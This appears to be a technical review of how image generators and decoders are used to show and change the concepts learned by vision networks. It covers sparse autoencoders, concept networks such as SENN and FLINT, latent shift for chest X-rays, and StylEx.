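# Image generators as decoders for showing and changing the concepts a vision network has learned

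## Learned concepts in vision networks and the problem of seeing them

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image as input and computes something from it, such as a class label, a depth map, or a general-purpose description for other programs to use. Inside the network, the image is represented only as arrays of numbers called activations. Concept-based interpretability research breaks these activations into parts and tries to attach a meaning to each, such as stripes, a wheel, or a yellow head. The methods that find the parts don't name them, so a second step is needed to work out what they mean. A growing group of methods uses image generators for this step. They raise or lower one part, turn the altered activations back into a picture, and use the change in the picture to identify the part's meaning. How much such a picture proves about the network depends on every stage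 of the procedure, beginning with how the network represents an image.

### From an image to a prediction

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, layer after layer. Each filter outputs a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. A layer with D filters produces D maps of height H and width W. Together, the maps give a vector of D numbers at each of the H × W positions. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision* (2025) calls this vector a "patch embedding" because each position corresponds to a patch of the input image. To classify the image, networks of the kind described in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) average each map over its positions, which leaves one pooled vector of D numbers. A final layer then computes a score for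 each class as a weighted sum of these numbers.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image of H × W pixels into squares of side P. This gives N = HW/P² patches, or 256 for a 256 × 256 image and 16-pixel squares. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, the patch token, and the network adds a code for the patch's position. The network also adds a class token, usually written [CLS], to the sequence; it belongs to no patch. In every layer, self-attention mixes information between all the tokens, so that by the last layer the [CLS] token holds a summary of the whole image, which a small classifier uses to compute the prediction. Unlike the [CLS] token, each patch token remains roughly tied to a place in the image.

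Many widely used networks come without a classifier. Meta's DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, and OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with captions. Both output general-purpose vectors, and users train their own classifiers on them. What these vectors contain is an open question, because no list of classes limits the possibilities.

### Concepts, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Individual units of a network are poor candidates for meaningful parts, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for patterns spread over many units. A concept, in this sense, is a direction in activation space, a subspace, or an entry in a learned dictionary that someone takes to stand for one visual property. Its concept activation is the number, or small map of numbers, that gives the concept's strength in a particular image. For a direction d of length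 one, the simplest activation is the projection z = a · d of the activation vector a. A subspace gives several coordinates instead of one. For a dictionary of m entries, the activations are the coefficients of a sum:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The full set d₁ … dₘ is the concept dictionary. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind this picture, called the linear representation hypothesis: the dictionary has far more entries than the space has dimensions, the entries are nearly orthogonal, and only a few coefficients are nonzero for any one vector. The paper's dictionary for DINOv2 has 32,000 concepts in a 768-dimensional space, with 8 active per token, and explains more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

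*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods for building such dictionaries as one problem under different constraints. Each method minimises the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction from the dictionary. In k-means clustering, each activation vector may use only one entry. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the entries to be at right angles to each other, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network computes the coefficients, most of which must be zero.

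The basic form of the sparse autoencoder takes two lines. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, train on vision transformers, it is

z = ReLU(E(a − b) + c)

â = Dz + b

where E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + β‖z‖₁. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second charges for the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and β sets the price. A common variant, which Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compare with the basic one, simply keeps the k largest coefficients and discards the rest. Each entry of z is a sparse feature, and the matching column of D is its feature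 direction, the vector that the feature adds to the activations when it is active. No labels enter the training at any point, which is why the features come out as numbered entries without names.

Two findings give reason to doubt that these entries are the definitive concepts of a network. When Fel, Lubana and their co-authors trained the same sparse autoencoder on the same DINOv2 data with a different random seed, the best match between the two dictionaries had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. They interpret this, as a first approximation, to mean that half of the concepts survived and half were new. Keeping every entry within the cloud of real activations, as they propose, makes the dictionary much more stable. The second finding is that the geometry of DINOv2 tokens may not fit the view of concepts as linear directions. It led Fel, Wang and their co-authors to propose that a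 token is a blend of prototypes, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours, so that a concept would be a bounded region rather than an endless direction. If they are right, moving an activation far along a feature direction may take it outside the region where the concept has meaning.

### Top-activating images

The usual way to interpret a concept is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at the k images that activate the concept most. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes two refinements: a mask that hides every patch where the feature is inactive, and a heatmap over the image that shows where the feature is strong. Localising the feature matters most in early layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) points out that features there often fire on only a few patches of an image,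 sometimes just one, so the whole image gives little clue to what activated them. It therefore argues for showing the patches alone.

The method can identify specific concepts. Stevens and his co-authors found a CLIP feature that fired on the streets of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. The nearest DINOv2 feature also fired on Brazilian scenes, but its top images in ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, were of lamps.

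Ranking cannot separate properties that occur together. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two sparse features that fire on almost identical images and regions, though one goes with the presence of a pattern and the other with its density. The paper's experiments include large sets of bird photographs, so suppose the pattern is the spotting on a bird's breast. Birds with dense spots have spots, so both features fire on the same birds, and both heatmaps highlight the same feathers. More examples of the same kind would not help tell the features apart. A heatmap can also highlight the wrong place. Fel and colleagues found "Elsewhere" concepts among the DINOv2 concepts that matter for classification. These concepts fire everywhere except on the object, so a viewer who goes by the highlighted region will describe the background, although the concept depends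 on where the object is.

People do not reliably notice when they have misread a feature. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 377 participants about features of six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw nine top-activating images, their heatmaps and one synthetic image. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new image, or described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. DINOv2's features drew the highest average confidence, 3.68, but ranked last of the six models' features on click accuracy and on agreement between people's descriptions.

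### Activation maximisation

The synthetic image in that study comes from the second older method, activation maximisation, also known as feature visualisation. Here one makes an image instead of searching for it. Starting from noise, an optimiser changes the pixels step by step in whatever direction raises the concept's activation, so that it looks for

x* = the image x that maximises zₖ(x) − R(x)

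where R is a penalty on unnatural images. Without some such restraint the result is mostly high-frequency noise, and much of the method's history since 2009 consists of better restraints. In principle the image should contain only what the concept responds to, free of the accidents of a photograph.

In practice, optimised images tend to fill up with repeats of one motif. In *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024) describe a bird concept that they identify as "yellow-colored head", which is hard to guess from the optimised image. The images would probably be no clearer for the spotted-breast pair, because an image that maximises either feature is likely to be covered in spots. Zimmermann and colleagues found that optimised images gave people no better insight into a network's behaviour than real examples did,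 as summarised in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

A deeper objection is that an optimised image may tell us little about how the network handles photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared the activations that optimised images and real photographs of the same class caused in the convolutional network Inception-V1. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes. They also proved that for any network unit there is another with the same maximum and minimum, reached at the same images, but very different responses to other images. The extremes alone therefore cannot guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image will activate a unit strongly or weakly. This result is about arbitrary networks, so optimised images may still be informative in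 particular cases.

Better constraints on the optimised image produce better pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) optimises an image until the distribution of its activations matches that of real reference images, and 58 participants rated the results well above those of earlier methods. But as *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) warned, a stronger image prior, or built-in knowledge of what natural images look like, makes it unclear whether a detail in the picture comes from the prior or from the network under study. This problem applies fully to generators, whose priors are stronger still.

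### Encode, change, decode, compare

Parekh and his co-authors propose controlling a concept's activation directly and watching the effect on the image. Earlier concept networks contained a decoder that rebuilt the input pixel by pixel, but their designers did not use it to show what the concepts meant.

In the spotted bird example, the network encodes a photograph into patch tokens, and the sparse autoencoder computes the activation of sparse feature k at each patch, say 3 on the breast and 0 elsewhere. In an intervention, the researcher multiplies this activation by a scaling factor λ and leaves all other concept activations unchanged. Setting λ to 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it as it was, and 2 doubles it. Because the dictionary is a plain sum, the intervention moves each breast token by (λ − 1) × 3 × dₖ and doesn't change the other tokens. An image decoder, which is any model that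 turns a representation into a picture, then decodes both the altered and the unaltered tokens. The researcher compares these two pictures, rather than the altered picture and the original photograph, because decoding itself loses or changes some detail.

If the spots vanish at λ = 0 and the plumage turns plain, the feature plausibly represents the presence of spots. If the spots spread out at low λ and crowd together at high λ, density is the better interpretation. The two features that shared all their top images now yield different pictures. This comparison relies on counterfactual pairs, which are generated images meant to differ in only one concept. No photographer could supply the same bird in the same pose with half the spots, so the image decoder has to generate it, which requires a model that has learned a good deal about how birds look.

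### Three kinds of image decoder

The oldest of the three is the autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. An encoder compresses the image into a short vector, and an image decoder rebuilds the image from it. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. In a plain autoencoder, this space may have gaps, where a point between two encoded images decodes to nonsense. The variational autoencoder (VAE) reduces these gaps by encoding each image as a small cloud of points, described by a mean and a spread, and by penalising clouds that differ from a standard bell-shaped distribution. Neighbouring points then decode to similar images, and a random point usually decodes to something plausible. The images are often blurred because, when a detail is uncertain, the decoder minimises pixel error by outputting an average of the possibilities.

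A generative adversarial network (GAN) avoids the averaging by dropping the demand for pixel-by-pixel agreement. A generator G turns a random latent vector w into an image, and a second network, the discriminator C, estimates the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts C to raise, and G to lower, the quantity

E[log C(x)] + E[log(1 − C(G(w)))]

where E stands for the average, taken over real images x in the first term and over random vectors w in the second. A blurred average is easy to tell from a photograph, so G has to produce sharp detail. In a well-trained GAN, moving w steadily in one direction often changes one aspect of the image smoothly, such as the age of a face. The drawback for interpretability is that a standard GAN has no encoder. Finding the w that reproduces a given photograph is a separate problem, and the solution is only approximate.

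Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε to give xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε, where αₜ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step t increases, and the network learns to predict ε from xₜ. To make an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. A condition, such as a caption or the activations of another network, can guide every step. Many diffusion models work in the latent space of an autoencoder instead of on pixels, to save computation. The image depends on the starting noise as well as on the condition, so two runs with the same condition can give different pictures, which makes it harder to compare two decoded images. One can fix the noise, but Gu and colleagues still consider the repeated denoising a reason to doubt whether the picture faithfully reflects the edited feature.

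### Three measures of image quality

Studies of these systems judge the decoded images mainly by three measures, all of which are better when lower. One is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the pixel values of two images. A low MSE means that the pixels match closely on average, but the images can still differ in an important detail. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing 1% of the pixels by 0.3 gives an MSE of 0.0009, and so does brightening the entire picture by an invisible 0.03. The first change could remove the eye stripe of a bird. A sharp image shifted sideways by a few pixels can also score worse than a blurred one.

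LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two images by the activations they cause in a pretrained vision network. It takes the difference at several layers, weights the channels so that the result fits people's judgements of similarity, and averages over positions. A low value means the two pictures would look alike to most people at a glance, and small shifts raise LPIPS less than they raise MSE. However, a low value does not guarantee that fine details such as spot density match, and LPIPS cannot measure any property that does not affect the network's activations.

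The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images. It passes both through a pretrained network, summarises each collection's feature vectors by their mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A low value means that the generated images, taken together, have much the same feature statistics as the real ones. It carries no information about whether any one image matches its input: a generator that ignored the input and produced a random realistic bird every time could score very well. Nor does it ensure that the images are recognisable. In the experiments of Görgün and colleagues with the network DenseNet121, which computed FID from the features of a ResNet50, an older method called DeepInversion reached a lower FID than VITAL, 0.20 against 0.27. Yet CLIP assigned only 10% of DeepInversion's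 images to the intended class, and 58.7% of VITAL's.

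## Earlier concept networks with autoencoder decoders

From 2018 on, several groups built classifiers that learn a dictionary of concepts during training, without concept labels, and predict the class from the concept activations. These groups included a decoder for another purpose and never used it to show a concept. On large photographs, its images would usually have been too blurry to help with that.

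### Three networks that predict from concepts

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, introduced the self-explaining neural network, or SENN. It generalises linear regression in two ways: concepts replace the raw inputs, and the coefficients may differ from image to image. With K concepts, the score is

f(x) = θ₁(x)z₁(x) + … + θ_K(x)z_K(x)

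where z_k(x) is the activation of concept k and a second network computes its relevance θ_k(x). Such a sum is easy to read only if the relevances stay nearly constant between similar images. SENN therefore penalises any difference between the true gradient of f and the gradient that f would have if the relevances were fixed numbers. The penalty needs the derivative of every concept with respect to every pixel, which makes SENN expensive for large images, as Parekh and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola worked mostly with small ones. On handwritten digits, one of SENN's concepts seemed to respond to the diagonal strokes common in 7s.

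*A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2020) proposed FLINT, a system that leaves the classifier as an ordinary network and trains a simpler one beside it. The simpler network computes concept activations from the classifier's hidden layers and predicts the class from them with a single linear layer. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, FLINT used 36 concepts, and the two networks predicted the same class for 93.2% of test images.

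*A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) presents a system, called FLAEM in later papers, that also separates the main prediction from the one made with concepts. On ImageNet, with 100 concepts, its main classifier reached 65.1% accuracy and the concepts alone reached 59.7%. In both FLINT and FLAEM, the concepts explain a close imitation of the classifier's decision, whereas in SENN they produce the decision itself.

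### The three training demands

The 2024 paper by Parekh and colleagues lists three demands that such networks place on their concepts. Fidelity to output means that the concept activations must suffice to predict the class. Fidelity to input means that a decoder must be able to rebuild the image from them. Sparsity means that only a few concepts should be active at once. The total loss is a weighted sum of the corresponding terms, together with each network's own additions, such as SENN's gradient penalty. With x̂ for the reconstruction, the terms are:

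| Network | Fidelity to output | Fidelity to input | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENN | classification loss against the true label | reconstruction loss between x and x̂ | a stated aim, without its own term in the published loss |
| FLINT | cross-entropy between the predictions of the two networks | ‖x̂ − x‖² | entropy terms and the sum of the activations |
| FLAEM | penalty when the two predictions differ | ‖x̂ − x‖² | none |

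FLINT uses entropy to make each image activate few concepts while different images activate different ones. It converts the activations of an image into shares that add up to one, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j), and computes the entropy H = −Σ p_k log p_k, which is low when one concept dominates and high when all are equally active. Training lowers H for each image and raises it for the average activations of a batch. For example, if two images have activations (5, 0) and (0, 5) on two concepts, each has an entropy of about 0.04, while their average, (2.5, 2.5), has the maximum of 0.69. Because entropy doesn't limit the overall size of the activations, FLINT also penalizes their sum, as a sparse autoencoder does.

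### What the decoder was for

If concepts only had to be faithful to the output, a network with ten classes and ten concepts could make each concept a copy of one class score. These concepts would predict the output well but explain nothing. A decoder could not rebuild the image from ten class scores, because they carry little information about colour, pose or background. The reconstruction term therefore makes the concepts keep information about the image that the network could discard if it only had to classify.

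Sarkar and colleagues tested this by training their system on CIFAR-10 with and without the decoder. Without it, the top-activating images of a concept no longer shared an obvious property, although accuracy rose slightly. The comparison shows only example images from one dataset, so it supports the idea but doesn't measure the size of the effect. Even with the decoder, each CIFAR-10 concept corresponded to a single class. Concepts covered several classes only on ImageNet, where many classes look alike. One such concept represented the faces of tigers, cheetahs and domestic cats.

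The decoder had no role after training. FLAEM does not run it when making predictions or extracting concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola list three ways to show what a SENN concept means: its top-activating images, a synthetic image that activates it and no other concept, or the filters that compute it. They chose the first, and they do not list decoding an altered activation. For each concept and class, FLINT shows three top-activating images, each beside an optimised version. The optimiser starts from a faint copy of the image and strengthens whatever the concept responds to. For a CIFAR-10 concept whose top images showed white dogs, the optimised versions suggested that the concept responds to the area around the eyes and nose.

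This display worked fairly well on simple images. Twenty people judged written descriptions of concepts that FLINT had learned from line drawings. They agreed with the correct descriptions in 77.5% of cases and rejected the deliberately wrong ones in 83.7%. Large photographs are harder, as with the yellow-headed bird in the previous section.

Sarkar and colleagues intervened on an image's concepts by setting the strongest activations to zero and predicting the class again from the rest. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 43.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.7% to 34.5% on ImageNet, so the concept-based prediction depended on the removed concepts. But they measured the effect by the predicted class, which doesn't show what a concept looks like. They could have used the trained decoder to turn the same altered activations into a picture.

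### Why squared pixel error blurs

How useful that picture would have been depends on the decoder's training loss. Suppose that several training images have the same concept activations, or code. The decoder receives only the code, so it has to output one picture c for all of them. Let m be the average of these images, pixel by pixel. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

E‖x − c‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − c‖²

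The cross term, 2 E[x − m] · (m − c), is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The first part does not depend on c, and the second is smallest when c = m, so the best possible output is the average of all images that share the code.

If two equally common images differ in one pixel, which is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, a decoder that outputs 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 for both. A decoder that outputs 0 or 1 has an error of 0 for one image and 1 for the other, an average of 0.5. Grey therefore gives the lower average error, although neither image contains grey. In the same way, a dark spot that may be in either of two places becomes two pale spots, and the fine pattern of a bird's plumage becomes a smooth patch. Using absolute error instead helps only partly, because the best output is then the median, which keeps what most of the images have at a pixel and drops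 what only a minority have.

Two photographs rarely have exactly the same code, but a smooth decoder must give similar pictures for similar codes, so the argument holds approximately. The blur gets worse as the image gets larger relative to the code. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, which FLINT's decoder has to recover from 36. A colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608. Sparsity makes the task harder because it leaves most of the numbers in the code at or near zero.

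Intervening by raising one concept activation therefore moves the output from one average to another. A large change that always occurs in the same place will survive the averaging, but a small one whose position varies may spread out until it is nearly invisible. The altered code may also be unlike that of any training image, in which case the training loss doesn't determine what the decoder should draw. MSE is a poor guide to these problems because minimizing it favors blurry images. On large photographs, FLINT's decoder has a lower MSE than a pretrained generator, though its reconstructions look less like the originals.

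### Autoencoders that did display a change

Outside concept networks, researchers had been looking at decoded changes for some time. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, modified the variational autoencoder so that single coordinates of its latent space would stand for separate properties. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where the KL term is the usual VAE penalty on clouds that stray from the bell-shaped distribution, which an ordinary VAE applies with β = 1. According to *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), the extra weight restricts how much information the code can carry and encourages a more factorised code, in which each coordinate varies independently. Changing one coordinate step by step and decoding each version is called latent traversal. Looking at images was even a way to tune the model, since Higgins and colleagues suggest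 choosing β by visual inspection when no labels are available. The averaging argument implies a price, however: the less a code carries, the more images share it, and the blurrier the output. The coordinates also belong to the autoencoder itself, so a traversal gives no direct information about any other network.

#### Measuring a concept's effect with a VAE

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, connected a VAE to a separate classifier f. Their concepts are properties that people have labelled, such as eyeglasses, and not units found in the network. The effect of a property C is

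E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

where "do" means that someone sets the property, instead of selecting images that happen to have it. The distinction matters when properties go together. If most photographs of bicycles also contain cars, a classifier will give them high bicycle scores even if it ignores the cars. To approximate the "do", Goyal and colleagues trained a VAE whose decoder receives a latent vector, the class label and the value of C. Decoding the same latent vector twice, with C = 0 and C = 1, gives a counterfactual pair, and the difference between the classifier's two outputs, averaged over many pairs, estimates the effect.

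They could check the estimate on images they had assembled themselves. In one test, a classifier learned to tell bathroom photographs from shower photographs after they had pasted an object into 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers. The true effect of the object was 0.694. The VAE gave 0.651, and a plain comparison of images with and without the object gave 0.841. A second version encodes a real image, flips C and compares the classifier's outputs for the original and the decoded image. It gave only 0.345, possibly because losses from decoding mix with the effect of the object. On face photographs, though, this version came close to its reference value.

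The face experiments also produced changes that a person could see. One classifier learned to tell women from men on pictures in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For one test image, the probability of "woman" fell from 0.88 to 0.40 when the VAE decoded the face without glasses. For a classifier whose training pictures had a 60–40 split, the probability for another face fell only from 0.94 to 0.92. Goyal and colleagues give no image-quality score, but the quality of the VAE affected the results. On coloured digits, estimates from a VAE with a convolutional encoder were 8 to 49% closer to the true effects than those from one with a simpler encoder. They also warn that a VAE can learn the correlations it is supposed to remove, for example by drawing cars when it should draw bicycles.

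#### Latent shift for chest X-rays

Latent shift, the method of Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, needs no labelled property. It combines any differentiable classifier f with an autoencoder that has learned separately to reconstruct X-rays. If z is the code of an X-ray and G the decoder, the method computes

z′ = z + s · ∂f(G(z))/∂z

and decodes z′. The gradient is the direction in latent space that raises the classifier's prediction fastest, and s is the size of the step. Negative values of s lower the prediction. Decoding a series of steps gives a short animation in which, for instance, a heart grows or shrinks as the predicted probability of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) rises or falls. Editing the pixels directly along the gradient would produce an adversarial attack, a change too faint to see that still alters the prediction. The decoder prevents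 this by keeping the result close to the X-rays it has learned to draw.

The image quality depended on the size of the code. With a large code, the changes were spotty and did not clearly vary the disease. With a smaller code, the heart visibly changed size, but if the code was too small, the reconstruction lost details such as the ribs. Cohen and colleagues settled on a code of 4,608 numbers. A readable change required some blur, because a code with room for every detail also gave the gradient many ways to raise the prediction without altering anything a doctor would recognise.

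Two radiologists then judged 240 predictions, half of them false positives, once with conventional heatmaps and once with latent shift. For correct predictions, latent shift raised their confidence in the model by 0.15 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.01). For false positives, their confidence did not change significantly, although Cohen and colleagues had expected it to fall. The animations therefore gave the radiologists little help in catching errors, but they did lead one radiologist to suspect that the classifier recognised pneumothorax (air around the lung) by the chest tube used to treat it.

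#### Concept vectors in an autoencoder

Latent shift computes a new direction for each image from the classifier's gradient. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025) instead used one fixed direction per disease in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*. They encoded 250 X-rays with the disease and 250 without it, trained a linear classifier to separate the codes, and used the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the concept vector. Adding the vector to a code should exaggerate the disease, and subtracting it should reduce it. Vectors for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) from two hospital datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.41 after averaging over several batches, compared with almost zero for random vectors, so they captured something common to both datasets.

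The decoded changes were convincing only for the heart. Maksudov and colleagues compared the changed pixels with boxes marking the disease, scoring each match as the area of overlap divided by the combined area. For cardiomegaly, the best concept vector scored 0.36 and latent shift scored 0.29. For atelectasis, the scores were 0.04 and 0.10, and for nodules, which are small round spots in the lung, both methods scored below 0.01. This score is a doubtful measure, because Cohen and colleagues found that larger codes improved it but made the animations worse. Still, Maksudov and colleagues report that diseases affecting small areas often showed no meaningful change. They suspect this is because the autoencoder reconstructs small features poorly and because these diseases can appear in many places in the lung, whereas the heart is always in roughly the same position.

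Both causes fit the averaging argument, but the decoder may not be the whole problem. A single vector cannot encode where in the lung each patient's disease lies, and latent shift, which computes a new direction for each X-ray, did better on atelectasis. Both methods failed on nodules, which is stronger evidence of a problem with the decoder.

### Stronger decoders and simpler images

One way to avoid the blur is to replace the decoder. Garg and colleagues (2024) built a concept network with a GAN as its decoder and trained the two together. Parekh and colleagues write that the system used a GAN because a more expressive decoder improves accuracy, and that users still had to interpret the concepts from the images that activated them most. Joint training also made the system harder to train, since GANs are known to be unstable.

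Another way is to put more information into the code. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) gave each concept an on–off value and a learned vector, which the decoder receives whenever the concept is on. Their training objective contains the usual requirements in probabilistic form, but replaces the sparsity penalty with a term that keeps the average rate at which each concept is on close to a preset value, such as 20%. The richer code lowered the reconstruction error from SENN's 0.81 to 0.51 on CIFAR-10, and from 1.10 to 0.72 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The two methods had similar errors on bird photographs. De Santis and colleagues still list the decoder among the limitations of their work, because it "struggles to effectively decode the learned concepts", and they show each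 concept by the seven images that activate it most. The vectors would also make a decoded picture harder to interpret, because it would depend on more than whether the concept is on. In their example, the vector of a vehicle concept may hold colour and size.

For simple images, a plain decoder can be enough. Parekh and colleagues compared FLINT with their 2024 system on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, using 25 concepts and a β-VAE as the generator. The MSE was 0.031 for FLINT and 0.029 for the β-VAE, and FLINT's changes were, if anything, slightly more consistent from image to image. They conclude that standard decoders also give viewable reconstructions on this dataset, and that the advantage of generative models grows with the complexity of the images. The averaging argument explains why a plain decoder works here. Each garment is centred, faces the same way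 and has no background, so shirts with similar codes also match closely pixel by pixel, and their average still looks like a shirt.

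## Concepts found in the generator and concepts found in the network

A generator trained on photographs produces much sharper images than the decoders of the early concept networks, and researchers can use one to study a classifier in two ways. They can search the generator's latent space for directions that change the classifier's output, then look at what those directions do to an image. This shows which visible changes affect the classifier's decision. They can also find a concept among the classifier's own activations and use the generator only to display it, which shows what a particular part of the network represents. The results are easy to confuse because each method produces a pair of pictures with one visible difference.

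### A generator as a prior for one neuron

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) kept the aim of activation maximisation but moved the optimiser away from the pixels. It adjusts the code y from which a generator G makes an image:

ŷ = the code y that maximises Φₕ(G(y)) − γ‖y‖

Here Φₕ is the activation of neuron h in the network under study, and γ is a weight, set to 0.005 in the experiments. Both networks stay fixed while the optimiser adjusts y. The optimiser keeps each entry of y within a range estimated from real photographs, and this limit substantially improved the pictures. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations of a late layer of CaffeNet, a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It was trained to produce pictures that matched the original photographs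 in pixels and features and that a discriminator could not tell from real ones.

To check how much of a picture came from this prior, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. They made the altered classes by shuffling the quarters of each image, swapping its colour channels, or blurring it. For the neurons that had learned these classes, the same generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colours or washed-out details. A neuron can therefore override the prior on coarse properties. The test did not cover details as fine as the spots on a bird's breast, where the neuron's influence would be hard to separate from the prior's.

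Other results show that the generator still affected the pictures. They were best for CaffeNet itself and got worse the less a network's architecture resembled CaffeNet's. The generator also drew the faces of people and animals poorly, so a picture without a face is weak evidence that a neuron does not respond to faces. Nguyen and colleagues chose the optimiser's settings by how the pictures looked, and they found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its neuron and how recognisable it was.

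Later versions of the method use diffusion models. In *DEXTER* (2025), an optimiser learns a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, so the result is a description as well as a picture. *Diffexplainer* (2024) compares a diffusion-based version directly with the 2016 method. For the class "ostrich", the diffusion model's image emphasised the legs, while the older generator drew ostriches. According to the paper, the legs are evidence of what the classifier focuses on. But two generators with different priors could also produce different pictures that activate the same neuron.

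In all this work, the neuron belongs to the network under study, and the generator only supplies the image. But there is no starting photograph, so there is no counterfactual pair to compare.

### StylEx: a search for changes that sway a classifier

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) presents StylEx, a system that starts from a photograph and looks for the relevant changes in the generator. StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, a GAN in which numbers called style coordinates control each layer of the generator. Earlier work found that changing one style coordinate often changes just one visible property. But an ordinary StyleGAN2 is trained without the classifier being explained, so it may have no coordinates for the properties that classifier uses.

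Lang and colleagues therefore included the classifier C in the training. An encoder E compresses a photograph x into a vector w. The system appends the classifier's output C(x) to w, converts the result into style coordinates with learned linear maps and offsets, and generates a copy x′ = G(E(x), C(x)). The encoder, generator and discriminator train together with the loss

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

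L_adv is the standard adversarial loss between generator and discriminator, and L_reg is a regulariser from StyleGAN2. L_rec makes the copy resemble the photograph in its pixels, in LPIPS and in its encoded vector. The classifier loss, L_cls = KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x)), penalises a copy if the classifier responds to it differently than to the photograph. Suppose the classifier gives a photographed leaf a 90% probability of disease. If the copy loses a few small blemishes and the probability falls to 50%, the penalty is about 0.51. If the copy keeps them and the probability is 88%, the penalty is about 0.002. Losing the blemishes would barely change a pixel loss. Appending C(x) to w also makes each style coordinate depend directly on the classifier's output, which encourages coordinates that affect the decision.

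After training, a procedure called AttFind searches the style coordinates. To explain the class "young", for example, it works as follows:

1. It takes photographs that the classifier does not label as young, shifts each style coordinate up and down in every one, and records how the score for "young" changes.
2. It discards any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions, because its effect is inconsistent.
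3. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
4. It sets aside the photographs in which this one change raises the score beyond a threshold, and repeats the search on the rest.

The last step lets later coordinates account for photographs that the earlier ones leave unexplained.

In the first part of the user study, participants saw two animations of one coordinate's effect, then chose which of two further animations showed the same coordinate. Guessing would be right half the time. Lang and colleagues compared StylEx with a method by Wu and colleagues, which selects the coordinates of an ordinary StyleGAN2 whose values differ most between the classes. In a separate test on 1,000 images, they measured how often changing up to ten coordinates reversed the classifier's decision. They ran this test on both methods and on AttFind applied to a StyleGAN2 trained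 without the classifier.

| Classifier | Correct answers, Wu | Correct answers, StylEx | Decisions reversed, Wu | Decisions reversed, AttFind on ordinary StyleGAN2 | Decisions reversed, StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 78.3% | 96.0% | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 85.0% | 98.3% | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 65.0% | 93.3% | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.0% | 91.6% | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
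| Retinal disease | not tested | not tested | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

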